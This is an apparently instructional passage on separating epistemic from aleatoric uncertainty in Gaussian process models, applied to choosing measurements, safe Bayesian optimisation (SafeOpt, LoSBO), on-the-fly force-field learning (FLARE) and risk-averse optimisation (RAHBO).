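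The epistemic part stayed low because the model's only input was time, and every moment of the task was within the demonstrated range. Table height was new but was not an input, so no kernel or length scale could have made v(x) respond to it. The aleatoric part was wrong because all four demonstrations used the same table. The teacher had not chosen to keep the height constant, and the demonstrations could not show whether it mattered.

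A person solved the problem by pushing the arm upwards during the motion. When the force exceeded 20 newtons, the software recorded the corrected positions as new reference points with very small variances and attached them to the nearer box so that they would move with it. The robot then succeeded in 14 of 15 arrangements of the boxes at three heights, compared with 9 of 15 for the uncorrected model.

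## Using the split to choose measurements and limit exploration

When a learner can choose its next measurement, separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty can change the choice. Suppose a model predicts the next measurement with a variance of 0.5 at each of two inputs, A and B, which are so far apart that measuring at one reveals nothing about the other. At A, the epistemic variance v is 0.45 and the noise variance σ² is 0.05. At B, v is 0.05 and σ² is 0.45.

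One measurement reduces the epistemic variance v at its own input by v²/(v + σ²), which is 0.405 at A and 0.005 at B. The information it gives about the function, ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), is 1.15 nats at A and 0.05 at B. A learner that ranks inputs by total variance ranks A and B equally at first. Whichever it measures first, it will measure A only once, because that lowers the total variance there to 0.095. Every other measurement will be at B, where the total can never fall below 0.45.

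Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty cannot change the ranking of candidate measurements when the noise variance is the same everywhere, and many users assume constant noise. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) recommends this assumption as a starting point because input-dependent noise models have more parameters and tend to need more data.

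### Limits on outcomes and limits on the function

Total variance is the right quantity for some decisions. Suppose values below a limit are unsafe, and the model predicts a value one unit above the limit at both A and B. The probability that a single outcome falls below the limit is 7.9% at either input, because it depends only on the total variance, v + σ², which is the same at both. The probability that the function itself lies below the limit depends on v alone, and is 6.8% at A and about four in a million at B.

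Over ten runs at the same input, the probability of at least one unsafe outcome is about 17% at A and 51% at B. The runs at A share most of their error, so they tend to be safe or unsafe together, while the runs at B are nearly independent. One trial run at A would also remove most of the uncertainty there, but no number of trials would make B less noisy.

Researchers differ on whether the safety limit applies to the function's value or to the noisy measurement. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call an input safe if the function's value there is at or above the limit, even if noise pushes a particular measurement below it. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* defines safe optimisation in terms of the noisy outcome, but the confidence bounds it then describes are for the function alone.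 It also distinguishes a less strict problem, constrained optimisation, which allows violations during the search and requires only the final choice to keep its outcomes within the limit with a chosen probability.

The choice between the two definitions should depend on the source of the noise. If a thermometer misreads a reactor's temperature, the error doesn't make the reactor hotter, so a limit on the function is enough. If gusts of wind push a drone off course, the noise can contribute to a crash, so the limit has to apply to outcomes. Input B is almost certainly safe in the first case but fails about one run in thirteen in the second.

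### Safe exploration with SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues designed the algorithm SafeOpt for problems such as electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where a bad setting can be painful. SafeOpt looks for the input with the highest function value while trying never to measure an unsafe one. It needs at least one input known to be safe, the limit h, and a number L that bounds how steeply the function can change. Each round has four steps:

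1. **Confidence interval.** The GP gives the interval m(x) ± β√v(x) at every input. SafeOpt keeps only the part that lies within all the earlier intervals, so an interval can never widen.
2. **Safe set.** If the lower end of the interval at a safe input is u units above h, every input within a distance u/L is also safe.
3. **Candidates.** Some safe inputs could still turn out to be the best, because the upper end of their interval is at least as high as the best lower end. Others could enlarge the safe set if the function there proved as high as their interval allows.
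4. **Measurement.** SafeOpt measures the candidate with the widest interval and updates the GP.

The interval uses v, which excludes the noise variance of a new measurement. If it used the predictive variance instead, it would never become narrower than ±βσ, and exploration would stop well short of the limit even where the function was known exactly. SafeOpt can reach only the safe inputs that it can certify step by step from where it starts, so it cannot reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region.

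Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended the method to several safety limits separate from performance. In practice they dropped L and counted an input as safe when the GP's interval lay above every limit. They used this version to tune two settings of a quadrotor's controller, each with a range 0.7 wide, with β = 2 and a length scale of 0.05. None of the 30 flights used settings that performed below the limit, set here at 95% of the initial controller's performance.

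Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the hyperparameters before the first flight. Estimating them from data that the algorithm is still choosing can give intervals that miss the true function, and the method's safety depends on those intervals.

### A length scale that is too long

Without L, the kernel's length scale determines how far the safe set extends. Suppose a measurement at 0 gives a value of 2, the limit is 0, and s² = 1, σ² = 0.1 and β = 2. The lower end of the interval stays above the limit out to 0.74 length scales. The safe set therefore extends to 0.74 with the correct length scale of 1, but to 2.97 if the length scale is wrongly assumed to be 4.

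At that edge, the model with the long length scale gives a 2.3% probability that the function is below the limit. Under the correct length scale the probability is 49%, because the measurement at 0 gives almost no information about an input nearly three length scales away. SafeOpt may test that edge on its next trial, since the most uncertain candidates are usually at the edge of the safe set. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) found the same effect in antenna tuning, where a changed length scale widened the safe region, which increased both exploration and the risk of choosing unsafe settings.

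### How often SafeOpt fails

SafeOpt's guarantee also needs a valid β, which depends on the norm bound B. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as fixing β at 2, 3 or 4. To see whether this matters, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran several versions of the algorithm 10,000 times on each.

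| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a safety violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

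Performance is how far the function's value at the chosen input is above the limit, as a percentage of the greatest distance possible. The results for β = 2 vary a lot between functions, so the averages may not match what someone with a single machine, and therefore a single function, would see. With the correct B there were no violations, but in 30% of the runs the intervals were so wide that the algorithm never got started. Doubling B as a precaution raised this to 68%.

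A valid formula for β does not protect against a wrong length scale either. Fiedler and colleagues used the correct norm but gave the GP a length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average. Both are far above the 1% allowed by the chosen confidence level.

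### Repairs

LoSBO, the last row of the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' own proposal. The name stands for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. It ignores the GP when deciding what is safe. If a measurement at one input gave the value y, the noise never exceeds E, and the function never changes by more than L per unit of distance, then an input at distance d is safe when

y − E − Ld ≥ h.

The true value at the measured input is at least y − E, and at a new input a distance d away it can be lower by at most Ld. With y = 2, E = 0.5, L = 1.5 and h = 0, every input within a distance of 1 is safe. This is certain if E and L are correct. The GP's v only guides the choice among safe inputs, so a bad kernel or a bad β can waste trials without making them unsafe.

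The good result in the table depends partly on information users may not have. Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%. In a real application, someone has to know L in advance, because estimating a slope from trials requires trials that are already safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues had dropped L for similar reasons. They found a kernel more intuitive to specify and warned that a wrong L leads to excessive caution or unsafe trials. Fiedler and colleagues have the better case for hard safety limits, because an engineer may well know how sensitive a machine is to its settings, but nobody has a good way to turn that knowledge into a value for B.

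LoSBO guarantees that the function stays above the limit, but noise can still push a measured value below it. If the noise never exceeds b, setting E to 2b instead of b keeps the measured values at newly admitted inputs above the limit too. Fiedler and colleagues suggest this to avoid false alarms, such as an emergency stop triggered by a noisy reading. Where the noise is real variation in the outcome, the same margin keeps the actual outcomes at those inputs above the limit.

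Noise often has no firm upper limit, and its size may change with the input. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses sampled noise values to bound such noise, even when it is occasionally very large. Standard safe methods explored too optimistically under this noise, which can lead to safety violations. The new method kept a Franka robot arm above its safety limit while improving the arm's performance.

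Another repair adjusts β during the search. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) does this by applying conformal prediction one trial at a time. The algorithm keeps a running count of violations and makes the safe set more conservative when they exceed an allowed rate. It doesn't need B, but it learns from violations, and an allowed rate of 5% permits two in 40 trials. That may be acceptable if a violation is a film recommendation that a user dislikes, but it is hardly acceptable if a violation is a drone crash.

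### When to run a quantum calculation

Simulations of materials also use the split, but wrong decisions there reduce accuracy or waste computing time rather than compromise safety. A molecular dynamics simulation moves atoms in tiny steps according to the forces on them. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate forces but can take more than a minute per step, even for about 30 atoms. A GP trained on DFT results can predict the forces much faster, as long as the atoms stay in arrangements similar to those in its training data.

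*On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues, 2019) describes FLARE, a system that automates the choice between GP predictions and DFT. At every step, the GP predicts each component of the force on each atom. If all the epistemic standard deviations are below a threshold, the simulation uses the predictions. Otherwise it runs DFT, adds the atoms with the most uncertain predictions, along with their surroundings, to the training data, and refits the hyperparameters.

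The threshold is the fitted noise standard deviation σ or, in some runs, twice that. With a threshold of σ, DFT runs when v exceeds σ², meaning that more than half of the predictive variance is epistemic. This is equivalent to an information threshold of ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats. Input A would trigger a calculation under either threshold, and B under neither.

In a simulation of 32 aluminium atoms, FLARE needed fewer than 50 DFT calculations for the first 5 picoseconds. Vandermause and colleagues then melted the crystal. The liquid contained many unfamiliar arrangements, and a burst of new calculations followed, but the total for all 10 picoseconds stayed below 100. They also ran a one-nanosecond simulation of a crystal with a missing atom, where neighbouring atoms occasionally hopped into the gap. This run needed no DFT after the first 400 picoseconds, which made it over 300 times faster than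 using DFT throughout. For five other materials, training took between 16 and 237 calculations, and the typical force error was between 3% and 10% of the largest forces.

Because DFT is deterministic, σ here measures what the GP cannot represent, such as the effects of larger groups of atoms and of atoms beyond a certain distance. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* calls such a term deterministic noise and points out that repeating an evaluation gives no new information. New arrangements of atoms still add information, so comparing v with σ² is still a useful test of whether more data of this kind would improve the model.

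However, when the aluminium melted, the fitted σ rose sharply because the liquid is harder to model, and the threshold tied to σ rose too. This kept the number of calculations down but allowed larger errors in the simulation. Someone who needs forces to a fixed accuracy should compare the total error with that accuracy, and change the model if σ alone is too large.

The epistemic part was also too small far from the training data. Vandermause and colleagues trained a GP on aluminium with atoms displaced by up to 5% of the lattice spacing, then tested it on displacements of up to 50%. The epistemic standard deviation rose above σ once displacements exceeded 5%. Beyond about 20% it levelled off near the limit set by the signal variance, while the errors kept growing well past it. Error bars on those forces would have been far too small, but running DFT would still have been the right decision.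 For that decision, v only has to rise above the threshold early enough, even if it never reaches the size of the error.

By 2026 much of this work had moved to neural-network force fields, which can represent more complicated interactions. *Force-Aware Neural Tangent Kernels for Scalable and Robust Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) again uses a kernel to choose training data, but derives it from a neural network. Varga-Umbrich and colleagues (2026) use the internal representations of a pretrained network for the same purpose. Both approaches could suffer from feature collapse.

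### When the noise is itself a cost

A learner can use v correctly and still favour noisy inputs. GP-UCB, a standard method in Bayesian optimisation, always measures where m(x) + β√v(x) is highest. Suppose two inputs have the same estimated value, but one has noise variance 0.05 and the other 0.45. Measurements reduce v more slowly at the noisier input, so m(x) + β√v(x) stays higher there. Bringing v down to the same level takes nine times as many measurements at that input, so GP-UCB will spend about 90% of its trials on it.

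Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, observed this on a test function with three equally high peaks and different noise at each. GP-UCB chose the noisiest peak most often. Their remedy is to change the goal. In place of f(x), the method maximises

f(x) − αr(x),

where r(x) is the noise variance at x and α sets how much the user dislikes variability. With α = 1, an input with the noise of B would need a function value 0.40 higher than one with the noise of A to be equally attractive.

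The noise variance is unknown too, so the algorithm, called RAHBO, measures each chosen input several times. It fits one GP for f to the averages of these measurements and another for r to their sample variances. The second GP also provides an interval for r(x), which the usual two-part split leaves out.

During the search, RAHBO uses the lowest noise in that interval, so that it doesn't skip an input just because nobody has measured the noise there. When it recommends a final setting, it uses the highest noise in the interval and the lowest plausible function value.

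Makarova and colleagues tested RAHBO on a simulation, built from real measurements, of the Swiss free-electron laser, where the aim was to maximise X-ray pulse energy. RAHBO recommended settings with much lower noise than GP-UCB's and only slightly lower average energy. They also tuned a classifier that detects credit card fraud, using five validation sets from different periods as the repeated measurements. Both methods had similar average error, but RAHBO's error varied less between periods.

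Repeats take a lot of computation when each one requires training a whole system. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026) adapts RAHBO to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Two training runs with the same settings can end very differently. The adapted method chooses the number of repeats based on the estimated uncertainty instead of keeping it fixed.

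A penalty on variance cannot replace a safety limit. Unexpectedly good outcomes increase the penalty as much as bad ones do, and a high enough average can outweigh any amount of noise. For the drone in gusty wind, the controller with the highest f − αr could still crash more often than its owner would accept.
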